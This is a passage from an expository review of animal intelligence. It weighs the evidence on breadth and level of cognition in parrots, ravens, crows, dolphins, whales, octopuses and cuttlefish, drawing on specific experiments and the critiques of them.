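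The birds had a lot of practice, including an average of 120 trials on the first condition, before moving on. But they were right on 72% of the first trials across all conditions, which is hard to explain by learning within each condition. Bastos and Taylor conclude that kea judge proportions and combine them with physical and social information. Yet a kea could pass every jar condition in the first two experiments with a simpler rule, choosing the jar with the larger surplus of food tokens over duds. When each jar held 20 food tokens, for instance, one had 80 more duds than food tokens and the other had 16 more food tokens than duds. A kea using this rule would still have to ignore the tokens below the barrier, so the evidence for combining two kinds of information is better than the evidence for judging proportions.

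Other parrots have done well on some problems and struggled with others. In *Memory for own actions in parrots*, trained birds repeated their last action, one of four, about 75% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In *Object permanence in the Goffin cockatoo (Cacatua goffini)*, Auersperg, Szabo and colleagues tested eight Goffin's cockatoos with hidden objects. The birds solved the early stages at once but took much longer on a later one. Their tool use in captivity also suggests that they can handle unfamiliar physical problems, an ability these tests would not have revealed.

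### The transparent cylinder

Parrots get some of their worst results on a much simpler test. An animal first learns to take food from either end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food, but must still go round to an opening without first bumping into the wall. The test measures what psychologists call motor self-regulation, the ability to stop an unhelpful movement.

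MacLean and colleagues gave this test to 36 species, most of them mammals, and found that those with the largest brains tended to do best. Great apes were among the top performers. A later study found that ravens and other members of the genus *Corvus* were right on 96% of trials on average, despite their much smaller brains. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) expected parrots to match these birds, but the 38 they tested were right on only 45% of trials (*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation?*). The orange-winged amazon, the only parrot among MacLean's 36 species, had scored 50.8%.

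If the test is fair, the parrots' failures matter a great deal for judging breadth, because failing easy tasks is typical of a specialist. The scoring accounts for some of the failures. Any touch on the tube counted as a mistake, even if the bird was only exploring it. When Kabadayi and colleagues counted only touches towards the food, the great green macaws' scores rose from 59% to 77% and the blue-throated macaws' from 51% to 67%. The grey parrots and blue-headed macaws stayed at about 35%. All four species improved over the ten trials, so the parrots could learn the task but often failed it at first.

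Parrots are also among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, which seems harder than walking round a tube. Miller and colleagues argue in a 2019 review that the two tests measure different things. Stopping a movement is close to a reflex, whereas waiting requires a choice between two rewards. The tests may therefore not belong on the same difficulty scale, and an animal that passes the waiting test but fails the tube test may not be behaving erratically.

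### Do ravens plan?

The scrub-jays that stored food in the room where they would need it the next morning appeared to plan ahead, but critics replied that jays naturally hide food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose tasks to avoid this objection, since ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

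Five ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, they learned that a particular kind of stone released food from a box and that certain other objects did not. In the bartering task, they had 35 trials of exchanging a token with a person for food. Later, they saw the baited box, or the person asking for a token, but had nothing to use. An hour after that, in a different place, they could choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person reappeared 15 minutes after the choice, out of sight of the place where the birds had chosen.

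The second experiment extended the delay to 17 hours. The third added a small treat to the tray, so a raven had to give up food now to get better food later. The fourth kept the treat but let the raven use its object almost at once.

| Experiment | Useful object chosen, tool task | Useful object chosen, bartering task | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 | 25% |
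| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 | 25% |
| 15-minute delay, with a treat on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 | 20% |
| Almost no delay, with a treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 20% |

The ravens usually kept the object and used it when the time came. In the first experiment, for example, they did so in 111 of the 143 cases in which they chose a token. They also chose correctly in all eight of their first trials, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 attempts. Kabadayi and Osvath consider first trials especially important because the birds had not yet been rewarded for choosing ahead of time.

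First trials rule out guessing, but they do not rule out learning during training. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a model that has no picture of the future. The model stores a value *v* for each action in each situation, and a value *w* for each situation or object. After every action, it updates both:

- Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)
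- Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, and *w*′ is its learned value. The learning rate α sets the size of each update. A person who trades food for tokens gains learned value because food follows. Picking up a token then gains value because it leads to that person, even though the token itself isn't food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

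Lind set α to 0.2, the good food to 6 and the small treat to 2. If the person starts with no value, the value of picking up a token is very close to 6 after 35 exchanges. Lind describes at least eight trials of tool training, which would bring the value of picking up the stone to about 3. Both figures ignore the small amounts the model subtracts for acting. A simulated raven would therefore tend to prefer either object to the treat before the experiment begins. The delay makes almost no difference because the stored values do not fade overnight. A simpler model without *w* fails because it drifts towards taking the treat.

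The model predicts choices well above chance, a dip when the treat first appears and near-perfect choices at the end. It is less accurate in the details, underestimating the ravens' success with tools and predicting that they will almost never choose the treat in the bartering task. The real ravens chose it in 15 of 56 trials. Lind had no data on how much the birds preferred one food to the other, so the values of 6 and 2 were assumptions, and different values might fit better. The simulation also assumes that a bird can hold on to an object and bring it to the right place. It therefore shows only that associative learning could have produced the ravens' choices.

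Kabadayi and Osvath's best evidence against the idea that the object had a fixed value for the birds is their last experiment. If the object were simply attractive, they argue, the birds should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay, but they chose it more often when the reward came sooner. Lind answers that the shorter delay also changed what the birds learned, because each correct choice now led directly to food. The ravens had also had many more rewarded trials by then, so the effects of delay and practice are mixed together.

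Osvath and Kabadayi had already replied to earlier critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), where they define flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in an area for which it has no special predisposition. In *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), they object that a theory dividing thought about time into two systems misdescribed their raven results. Lind accepts their definition but points out that the simulated birds meet it too. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether planning requires imagining the future or only acting in a way that prepares for it.

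As with the jays, if associative learning explains the ravens' behavior, that would lower the estimate of their level of intelligence but not of its breadth, because they still handled two unfamiliar problems. Unlike an animal that relies on associative learning alone, one that can imagine a future could prepare for situations its training never covered.

A better test would make the right object depend on which problem is coming. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes such an experiment. Crows watched a person set up one of several devices and later had to choose a tool for it. Three of the four crows changed their choice to suit the device, which they would not have done if they had simply given each tool a fixed value. But a crow could have succeeded by learning which tool went with each device and remembering which device it had seen. Only four of the original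 nine birds passed the training, and a published paper challenged the result. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) responded to the challenge in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

New Caledonian crows can also use one tool to get another. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) gave seven crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence, and warned that several mechanisms could produce this behaviour. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* considers a later experiment more conclusive. The crows had to take a tool to the correct device to get a second tool, which they then used to get food, and they could not see one part of the problem from another. A crow that solves this without error has to remember which device holds what and use that memory before any food appears.

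### Specialised skills and new problems

Such successes are weaker evidence of breadth when they are close to what the species already does. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, can remember around 10,000 places where they have stored food, which is a very high ability but on one kind of problem. Like other critics of the work on corvids, Bastos and Taylor think that the family's most impressive results come mainly from such specialities. New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, so a new tool is less foreign to them than it would be to a raven.

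Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, gave crows a new problem in which food floated out of reach in a tube of water. The crows did not drop in stones at first, but they quickly learned to do so and to pick objects that would raise the water. Some threw away useless objects before seeing what effect they would have. When the link between object and reward was arbitrary instead of physical, the crows failed to learn which objects worked. Taylor and colleagues conclude that associative learning alone cannot account for these results. The results are good evidence that the crows do not treat all cues alike, though evolution might also have made some associations easier for a tool-using bird to learn.

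Corvids that don't habitually use tools can also do so. Rooks do not use tools in the wild but do in captivity. In *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, Giri and Garcia-Pelegrin (2025) report that Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo used a hooked stick to get food out of closed containers. The researchers suggest that the whole family shares the mental foundation for tool use and that a species uses tools when its surroundings demand it. If so, tool use looks more like a general skill than a separate adaptation in each species. The various tool-using crows would also have inherited this foundation from a common ancestor, so they could not count as separate origins of it.

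Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it, is less tied to any one way of life. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Dmitry Balakhonov and Jonas Rose trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a task that other researchers had given to monkeys. Coloured squares appeared on a screen, vanished and came back with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square. The crows were right about 95% of the time with two squares, 82% with three, 76% with four and 57% with five.

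Balakhonov and Rose estimate the capacity of both crows and monkeys at about four squares. This is a little high for the crows, since the direct calculation gives 3.1 and the modelling gives 3.4. The crows did better than the monkeys with few squares, but their performance fell more steeply beyond their limit. As in the rats' odour test, every trial posed the same kind of problem, so the steep fall is not evidence of breadth. The result compares levels of capacity, and suggests that crows have about as much of this basic resource for solving problems as monkeys do.

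Ravens provide the strongest evidence of breadth in either group, because the same few birds succeeded across most of the test battery, and other ravens did well at bartering and tool tasks far from their normal life. Parrots have done very well on some unfamiliar problems and failed some apparently easy ones. It is unclear whether any single parrot is this uneven, because the successes belong mainly to Griffin and the kea, and the failures mainly to young macaws and grey parrots. Testing the same adult parrots on logic, probability, the cylinder task and the battery would help settle this. Ravens are better candidates than parrots for minds that are broad but weak. Apart from following moved cups, they do about as well as apes on many kinds of task, but few of these tasks would be hard for an adult human.

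## Whales and dolphins

No one has given whales or dolphins a test battery like the one the ravens took. The nearest substitute is the work of the psychologist Louis Herman, whose laboratory in Honolulu studied bottlenose dolphins from 1969 to 2003. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) lists eight dolphins, and most of the important results come from four of them. The laboratory tested the same few animals on language, memory, imitation and knowledge of their own bodies, so the results are evidence about the range of dolphins' abilities as well as their level.

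### Commands in invented languages

Herman's best-known subjects were two females, Akeakamai and Phoenix. The Los Angeles Times' *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers* reports that they came from the Gulf of Mexico in 1978, when they were two or three years old. Akeakamai learned words as gestures of a trainer's arms and hands, while Phoenix learned them as computer-generated sounds played through an underwater speaker. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Thinking About Dolphins*, the trainers eventually had about 50 words, enough for more than 1,000 commands of up to five words.

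Phoenix's grammar followed the order of the actions, whereas Akeakamai's put the destination first. The trainer signed "basket, ball, in" to have Akeakamai put a ball in a basket. Herman explains in *Intelligence and rational behaviour in the bottlenosed dolphin* that this order prevented her from obeying one sign at a time. When she saw "basket", she could not yet know whether to bring something to the basket or jump over it. Word order also changed the meaning. "Surfboard, swimmer, fetch" meant that she should take the swimmer to the surfboard, and "swimmer, surfboard, fetch" meant the reverse.

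Many of the reversed commands were new to Akeakamai, and she carried out most of them correctly. She also followed longer commands that nobody had taught her. She already knew commands that moved one object to another, and commands that used "left" or "right" to pick out an object. The first time her trainers combined the two, she understood that "right, hoop, Frisbee, fetch" referred to the hoop on her right and "hoop, right, Frisbee, fetch" to the Frisbee on her right. She could not have done this by memorising whole commands. X-Ray Mag's *Dolphins comprehend sentences* reprints the summary of the original study, which reports scores far above chance, with controls for accidental cues and biased observers.

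The table gives some of the success rates. Elele was a younger female who joined the laboratory later.

| Task | Dolphin | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commands of two to four words | Akeakamai | 23 of 24 |
| Reporting whether a named object is in the tank, with one object there | Akeakamai | 92% when present, 94% when absent |
| The same, with three objects there | Akeakamai | 72% when present, 78% when absent |
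| Obeying a trainer's gestures on a television screen | Akeakamai | 12 of 14 |
| Obeying a trainer's gestures on a television screen | Phoenix | 18 of 19 |
| Performing an action, then repeating or changing it three times on command | Phoenix | About 80% of 160 sequences |
| Touching a named object with a named part of the body | Elele | 80% of 60 commands |
| Tossing a named object with a named part of the body | Elele | 68% of 50 commands |

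Phoenix had to get four steps right in a row, so her 80% success rate implies about 95% accuracy at each step, if her errors were independent. Elele would have succeeded by chance only 11% of the time. Akeakamai's reports on the contents of her tank are useful because the researchers made one task harder by a known amount, which is rare. Her accuracy fell by about 16 to 20 percentage points.

A sea lion called Rocky makes these feats harder to interpret. In *Combinatorial Relationships Learned by a Language-Trained Sea Lion*, Gisiner and Schusterman (1992) describe teaching her 23 signs, which they combined into more than 7,000 commands. Her grammar also put the destination first, and she obeyed new combinations the first time she saw them. Gisiner and Schusterman attribute her success to ordinary reward-based learning. Rocky had learned to treat all object signs alike, so she applied what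 she learned about a few of them to the rest. She had also learned which class of sign usually came next. When the researchers gave her signs in an unfamiliar order, she refused to act in 55 of 70 trials and never carried out the whole command, even though each sequence contained enough information to identify one response.

Akeakamai seems to have been more flexible. The sequence "speaker, water, pipe, on" broke the rules of her language, but she ignored "water" and put the pipe on the speaker. However, Rocky could also often ignore extra signs if the order was familiar, and nobody gave the two animals the same set of faulty commands, so it is unclear how much more flexible the dolphin was. Ronald Schusterman complained in Time's *Can Animals Think?* that researchers had rushed into language experiments before anyone had studied the simpler abilities behind them. His results with Rocky support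 his complaint, because an animal could pass most of Herman's tests with flexible categories and a few rules about order.

### Imitation, pointing and mirrors

Herman's laboratory tested imitation by placing two dolphins where they could see each other. One performed an action, and the other's trainer then signed either "imitate" or a different command. All four dolphins tested obeyed both kinds of sign, which a dolphin that copied automatically could not have done. They also copied people, which required matching parts of very different bodies. For example, when a person raised a leg, the dolphin raised its tail.

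Akeakamai also imitated sounds. *Vocal mimicry of computer-generated sounds and vocal labeling of objects* (1984) reports that before training she had only a few stereotyped whistles, none resembling the computer-generated sounds she later copied. In two cases she reproduced the shape of a sound exactly an octave too high or too low. Marino and colleagues call dolphins the only mammals besides humans that extensively imitate both sounds and actions. Imitating both is some of the best evidence of breadth in the record, because the two skills use different senses and different muscles.

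Akeakamai also understood pointing. When her trainer pointed at a surfboard, then at a hoop, and signed "fetch", she took the hoop to the surfboard, though she had never been trained on such sequences. Untrained dolphins are less consistent. *Comprehension of signs by dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* reports tests of six captive dolphins. In the first 12 trials of each kind, three dolphins beat chance when a person pointed at an object, two when the person looked at it, and none when the person held up a copy of it. Akeakamai's years of training may therefore have mattered a great deal.

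The evidence from mirrors is much weaker. In the usual test, an experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If it uses the mirror to inspect the mark, it presumably recognises itself. Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported in 2001 that two dolphins had passed, and Marino and colleagues treat the result as established. Güntürkün (2014), in *Is Dolphin Cognition Special?*, lists several faults in the study. In the first experiment, the control was a sham mark, a touch that left nothing visible. Once real marking had begun, the dolphin spent more and more time at the mirror after sham marks too. In the second experiment, much of the extra time the marked dolphin spent at the mirror's location seems to have come from trials in which the mirror was covered or absent. The study also never tested whether real marks produced more inspection than sham marks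 while a mirror was visible. Dolphins may recognise themselves, but this study is not good evidence that they do.

### Traditions in the wild

Some wild dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, tear sponges off the seabed and wear them over their snouts, apparently to probe the bottom for food. Daughters usually pick up the habit from their mothers. Güntürkün considers this modest compared with the tool use of apes, parrots and crows, and notes that it gives the dolphins no obvious advantage. Neighbouring groups of killer whales in the eastern North Pacific differ in their calls, feeding methods and even play, and Marino and colleagues attribute these differences to learning.

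*The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* reports that all the singers in a humpback whale population share a song, which changes within and between seasons. Songs also spread from one population to another across the South Pacific, although few whales make the journey. The natural explanation is that the males copy one another.

In *Song Morphing by Humpback Whales*, Mercado (2021) doubts that humpbacks learn new songs by copying each other. Populations that cannot hear each other change similar songs in similar ways, and old patterns return years later in different places. Mercado suggests that singers may be adjusting their songs to local conditions within limits set by their genes. That would explain the parallel changes, but copying more easily explains songs that spread from one population to the next in sequence. Researchers also disagree about whether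 the songs improve, as human technology does. *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?* finds that songs become more complex as they evolve within a population. But nobody has yet linked a more complex song to more offspring, so the paper describes the evidence of improvement as ambiguous.

### Structure and meaning in whale sounds

Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short bursts of clicks in recognisable patterns. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024) analysed 8,719 codas from one Caribbean clan and found four features that the whales combine freely:

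- Rhythm is the pattern of gaps between clicks.
- Tempo is the overall speed of the coda.
- Rubato is a slight stretching or squeezing of the gaps compared with the codas before it.
- Ornamentation is an extra click on a standard pattern.

Rhythm and tempo each fall into a small number of types. Whales in an exchange respond to all four features, so the variation is unlikely to be accidental. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025) describes a fifth kind of variation. Two codas with the same clicks at the same intervals can differ in the quality of their sound, somewhat as the vowels *a* and *i* differ when sung on the same note.

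These features give sperm whales a very large number of distinguishable signals, but the number doesn't show what the signals mean, or whether they mean anything. Similarly, a pianist who can play ten tunes at five speeds each has 50 distinguishable performances, none of which has to mean anything. The 2024 study leaves the function of many codas open.

Statistical resemblance to human language does not settle the matter either. *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song* (Youngblood, 2024) reports three well-known regularities of language in the bird's song: a few elements are very common while most are rare, common elements tend to be short, and longer sequences tend to consist of shorter elements. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (2024), people played a memory game with meaningless sequences, which came to resemble language statistically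 as they passed from one learner to the next. Repeated learning can therefore produce this structure by itself, and whale songs and codas may have acquired it the same way.

To learn what a signal means, researchers must know when animals produce it and how listeners respond. They have made the most progress with dolphins' signature whistles, which work like names. Dolphins learn these whistles and use them to address one another, as some parrots do with their own calls. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Researchers awarded for identifying first evidence of possible language-like communication in dolphins*, about half the whistles of a well-studied group near Sarasota, Florida, are not signature whistles. Kemeny (2025) reports in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?* that some of these other whistles have a consistent form that suggests a shared meaning. Names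 are good evidence of social learning, but they don't show that dolphins form sentences. The dolphins in Honolulu understood word order in invented languages, but nobody has shown that wild dolphins use anything similar among themselves.

### The dispute over large brains

Because whales have such big brains, many people believed they were highly intelligent before anyone had tested them. In 2006, the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that these brains had evolved to be large in order to produce heat. He argued that they contain unusually many glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and that these multiplied when the oceans cooled around 34 million years ago. If so, brain size would not indicate how intelligent a whale is.

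Marino, Butti and colleagues (2008), in *A claim in search of evidence*, expand their earlier reply to this theory. Toothed whales' brains became large for their bodies mainly because their bodies shrank, and smaller bodies are harder to keep warm. Whales' ancestors should have needed extra heat most when they first moved from land into water, but their brains did not expand then. Manger also relied on an estimate that an animal loses heat about 90 times faster in water than in air, but later work put the figure between 1.6 and 4.5. The share of glial cells rises with brain size in mammals generally.

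These are strong objections to the heat theory, but they don't show that large brains made whales broadly intelligent. Marino and colleagues suggest that toothed whales first used their larger brains partly for echolocation, which is locating objects by the echoes of their own clicks. An animal whose brain grew for that purpose could be a specialist. Herman rejects this possibility, citing anatomists who see too little evidence that toothed whales devote an unusually large area of cortex to sound. He argues more convincingly that only behaviour can measure intelligence.

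Brain size also doesn't support a single conclusion about all cetaceans. The encephalisation quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Güntürkün gives figures of about 7 for humans, 4.95 for the rough-toothed dolphin and 0.16 for the blue whale. Absolute brain size gives a different ranking, and neuron counts further complicate the comparison.

Manger turned to behaviour in 2013. According to Discover's *Are Dolphins Not as Smart as We Thought?*, he concluded that cetaceans are no more intelligent than other vertebrates. His best point is that other species match the dolphins' famous successes. Chimpanzees and bonobos combine symbols, elephants and magpies have passed mirror tests, and grey parrots are about as good with numbers. Güntürkün agrees that dolphins have no unique ability. But an animal that is matched by a parrot at numbers, a bonobo at word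 order and a dog at following a pointing finger may still have a broader range of abilities than any of them.

Manger is less convincing on how dolphins learn. In one experiment, a dolphin had learned to choose the larger of two quantities. The researchers then rewarded it for choosing the smaller one in a few pairs, and it went on to choose the smaller quantity in new combinations without reward. Manger objects that the dolphin took a long time to learn the reversal. Güntürkün replies that the speed of retraining matters less than the immediate transfer to new cases. The reply is sound, though the experiment had only one subject.

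Güntürkün concludes that dolphins are in many respects generalists that perform at a high level overall. This is plausible, but it is based on combined results from different animals in different laboratories, so an individual dolphin's abilities might be less even.

### Testing animals that live by sound

A dolphin has no hands to lift a cup, pull a string or hold a stick, so many standard tests of physical reasoning would need a new design. It also relies heavily on hearing, has no colour vision and sees about as sharply as a cat or dog. Early work in Honolulu shows that a poorly suited test can make dolphins seem far less capable than they are. Herman's team gave dolphins a long series of problems, each with two choices, one of which always earned a reward. An animal that has grasped the idea needs only one trial to find out which choice is right, so the test measures success on the second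 trial. With visual problems, three dolphins did not reliably improve. One of them, Kea, later did the task with sounds and improved methods, and was right on about 93% of second trials, as good as the best primates.

Published studies may make a dolphin's abilities look more even than they are. Researchers who spend years with one dolphin naturally concentrate on what it can learn, and they rarely report results from a planned series of easy tasks across many domains. A list of successes therefore cannot show how evenly a dolphin performs.

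The evidence supports the claim that a few intensively trained bottlenose dolphins could solve many different kinds of problem. They were well below adult humans in language, where they managed commands of five words, but closer in memory. A dolphin named Kea could remember four or five sounds from a list, and Herman puts the human limit at five to seven items. Researchers can only guess whether an average dolphin could solve as wide a range of problems as Akeakamai, or how dolphins rank against ravens. For sperm whales and humpbacks, they have brain measurements, observations of social life and recordings that they cannot yet interpret, but none of these shows how many kinds of problem a whale can solve.

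## Octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses can grip, pull and unscrew things, so they are easier than dolphins to test on physical problems. But most of the evidence about memory for past meals and waiting for better food comes from cuttlefish. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues explain in *Grow Smart and Die Young* that the ancestors of octopuses lost their shells about 275 million years ago, while those of cuttlefish and squid kept theirs inside the body. A result from one group therefore can't simply be assumed to hold for the other, although popular accounts tend to merge the two into one clever animal that opens jars, remembers what it ate and resists temptation.

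*The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) estimates that biologists have detailed information on about 60 of the 800 or so known cephalopod species. Much of the work on octopus learning concerns just one of these, the common octopus.

### A nervous system spread through the arms

Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, gives the following figures for an octopus's neurons.

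| Part | Neurons | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million | Choosing, starting and stopping actions; learning and memory |
| Two optic lobes | 120–180 million | Processing what the eyes see |
| Eight arms | About 350 million | Touch, taste and the details of movement |

The arms contain 60 to 68% of an octopus's neurons. A single arm has about 44 million, almost as many as the central brain. Yet only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, so the arms must process most of their sensory information locally. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes a nerve cord running down each arm past 200 to 300 suckers. The cord thickens at the base of each sucker into a small control centre for that sucker and the muscle around it.

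When experimenters electrically stimulated the central brains of octopuses, one area made the animals walk, another made them swim, and a third changed the colour of their skin. But the experimenters could not make a chosen arm move by itself. Carls-Diamante infers that the octopus brain lacks the point-by-point map of the body found in a mammal's brain, and instead sends general commands to several arms at once.

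An octopus's arms can do a lot without the brain. The suckers of a severed arm went on grasping whatever touched them for up to three hours, and more strongly than those of an intact animal. When an experimenter pricked the arm, it pulled away and bent so that its suckers would meet the needle. Severed arms also produced reaching movements almost identical to normal ones. The brain can therefore choose a ready-made movement and adjust its direction and speed, without having to work out every bend in a reach.

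Researchers know less about how the arms work together. A ring of nerve fibres joins them at the base, and *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that the nerves outside the brain can coordinate some sensing and movement between arms. The brain is also involved, since octopuses can use sight to guide an arm.

This arrangement may limit how an octopus can use what it learns. *A standardized battery of tests to measure Octopus vulgaris' behavioural performance* (Borrelli, Chiandetti and Fiorito, 2020) explains that the brain stores what the animal learns by sight separately from what it learns by touch, and that there is no evidence that the two systems combine information as mammals' brains do. Octopuses can distinguish textures by touch, but in early experiments they could not distinguish shapes this way. An octopus that has learned to recognise an object by sight might have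 to learn to recognise it again by touch.

### Learning by watching

The best-known claim about octopus learning comes from an experiment Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto published in 1992. They used food and mild electric shocks to train octopuses to choose between a red ball and a white one, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Armed But Not Dangerous*. Untrained octopuses watched from adjoining tanks. According to India Environment Portal's *Not just any old mollusc*, each observer saw four choices and then faced the two balls alone. Most observers immediately chose the same ball as the trained octopus, and they still did well five days later.

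One objection is that octopuses may prefer red balls anyway. Boal (1996) lists Fiorito and Scotto's figures for unrewarded choices, in which octopuses picked the red ball 53% of the time on the first day and 78% on the fifth. But a preference for red can't explain why observers also tended to copy octopuses that chose white.

What the observers learned is less clear. Seeing another octopus seize a ball may draw attention to that ball, an effect psychologists call stimulus enhancement. The observer would then attack the same ball without having learned that it brings food. Fiorito has repeated the result with another colleague, but a replication by a different laboratory would be more convincing.

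Borrelli, Fiorito and colleagues later tried a harder task. They let 55 octopuses watch a trained octopus pull open a drawer in a black box and take out a crab. The drawer had no handle, and the observers could not see the crab. After two demonstrations, 27 of the 55 got the crab from the box, and after two more the next day, 29 did. There was no control group, since every octopus had watched, so it is unknown how many would have opened the box without a demonstration. The octopuses touched the box sooner on the second day, but by then many had already handled it.

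Borrelli and colleagues, who had expected better results, suggest that octopuses find it hard to use what they see to guide touch. In a separate experiment, cuttlefish that watched others hunt did not become better hunters. We cannot tell from the evidence whether octopuses can learn flexibly from each other or just pay more attention to whatever another octopus has attacked.

### Puzzle boxes

*Pull or Push?* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016) tested how well octopuses adapt when a problem changes. Seven wild-caught octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped container with shrimp inside. The researchers then put one leg of the container through a tight hole in a partition, leaving the other leg on the far side. Octopuses naturally grab and pull, but pulling jammed the container, so they had to stop and lever the corner through the hole.

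After the octopuses mastered this, Richter and colleagues replaced the transparent partition with an opaque one. Next they turned the container upside down, and finally they varied its position at random between four orientations. All seven octopuses met the standard of 80% success at every stage. Most slowed down when the task changed but adapted quickly, and six of the seven passed the last stage in a single day. They did about equally well in all four orientations, although they had practised only two.

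Amodio and colleagues describe these results as incompatible with simple trial and error. Richter and colleagues argue that trial and error cannot explain the whole experiment, because performance differed between animals and between stages, but they think the octopuses very likely used it in the last stage. Moving the container around until it comes free should work in any orientation, whether or not the octopus understands its shape. The differences between stages are weak evidence against trial and error, since a harder puzzle would also slow down an animal using only trial and error.

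The experiment is good evidence that octopuses can adjust their movements flexibly, but weaker evidence that they can reason. It also tests skills that octopuses specialise in. Wild octopuses reach into crevices for prey, and they open clams and mussels by pulling the shells apart or drilling through them, depending on the prey's size and species.

Success at one stage did not predict success at the next. One octopus learned to open the container in four days but took 24 days to get it reliably through the hole. Another took 16 days to learn to open the container but was then among the quickest to get it through the hole. Richter and colleagues suggest that an aggressive animal might be good at forcing a container open but bad at easing it through a gap.

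Borrelli and colleagues gave their 55 octopuses a different kind of box, made of clear plastic with a crab inside. An octopus could reach the crab through any of three openings, one to pull, one to unscrew and one hinged like a door. Within ten minutes, 41 octopuses (75%) had opened the box and caught the crab. Six others opened it but left the crab alone, so some of the octopuses that failed had still solved the problem.

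Octopuses have also failed at tasks that look easier. Richter and colleagues report that octopuses in an early experiment did not learn to pull a lever for food, a routine task for laboratory rats. The failure may have been partly due to the equipment, because octopuses tend to pull on movable objects until the objects break.

Reversal learning tests depend less on skill with the arms. An animal learns that one of two options brings food, and then the experimenter switches the correct option, usually several times. *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* explains that some animals eventually need only one mistake to notice the switch. Octopuses have succeeded in several such studies, but *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus* (Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues, 2017) points out that the procedures may have affected the results.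 Some experimenters gave extra training on the newly correct option, some used strong punishment, and some may have given unintended hints.

### Shells, stones and hunting partners

In the wild, veined octopuses pick up pairs of coconut shell halves, carry them around and later assemble them into a shelter. Carrying the shells makes an octopus conspicuous and brings no immediate benefit, so Amodio and colleagues consider that it might involve planning. But nobody controls what wild animals have already learned, and they also suggest a simpler explanation, that the octopus may have escaped a predator by hiding in shells and learned to value them. Lind's simulated ravens came to value a token in the same way, without representing the future.

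Without a controlled experiment like the one with New Caledonian crows, we cannot tell from the veined octopus's use of coconut shells whether octopuses plan. The behavior also involves only one kind of object with one use. Several other octopus species block the entrances to their dens with stones, which suggests that building a shelter comes naturally to octopuses and that the veined octopus has found a new material for it.

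Octopuses squirt jets of water to drive off scavenging fish, to help them burrow and to clear away the remains of food. Amodio and colleagues doubt that these are fixed reactions to a nuisance, because octopuses also squirt floating objects in what looks like play. Using one action for several purposes is modest evidence of flexibility.

Some octopuses also hunt alongside fish. On the Great Barrier Reef, groupers signal the position of hidden prey to octopuses with the same display they use for moray eels. The partnership would make sense, because a grouper is fast in open water and an octopus can reach into cracks. When Amodio and colleagues reviewed these observations, however, nobody had seen an octopus catch anything in this setting. A 2024 study by Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues tracked hunting groups of octopuses and several species of fish. The fish mostly determined where the group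 went, while the octopus determined whether and when the group moved. Octopuses also punched some of the fish. This is flexible behaviour for an animal that otherwise lives alone, but an octopus could manage it just by following fish that tend to find food and hitting those that get in the way.

### Memory and waiting in cuttlefish

The best evidence for memory of particular events in cephalopods comes from cuttlefish. Pendleton and Clayton describe a test of whether cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and how long ago. Different foods became available again at different places and after different intervals, so a cuttlefish had to combine all three kinds of information to get the food it preferred. Five of six mature cuttlefish and all six old ones reached the required standard three days in a row.

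Another experiment provides evidence that cuttlefish remember the circumstances in which they learned something. What a cue meant depended on the setting where the animal had encountered it. The cues looked identical at the test, so the cuttlefish had to recall the original setting. Nine of the ten animals learned the task within six days. All those tested chose correctly after an hour, and the group still did better than chance after three hours.

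These results are harder to explain by simple habit than the coconut-shell results, because the right choice changes with time or setting. But they may reflect a specialised ability. A predator that returns to places where it has found prey needs to know what was there and when, just as a scrub-jay needs to know which of its hidden food has gone off. Nobody has shown that cuttlefish can use this kind of memory for a problem unrelated to feeding.

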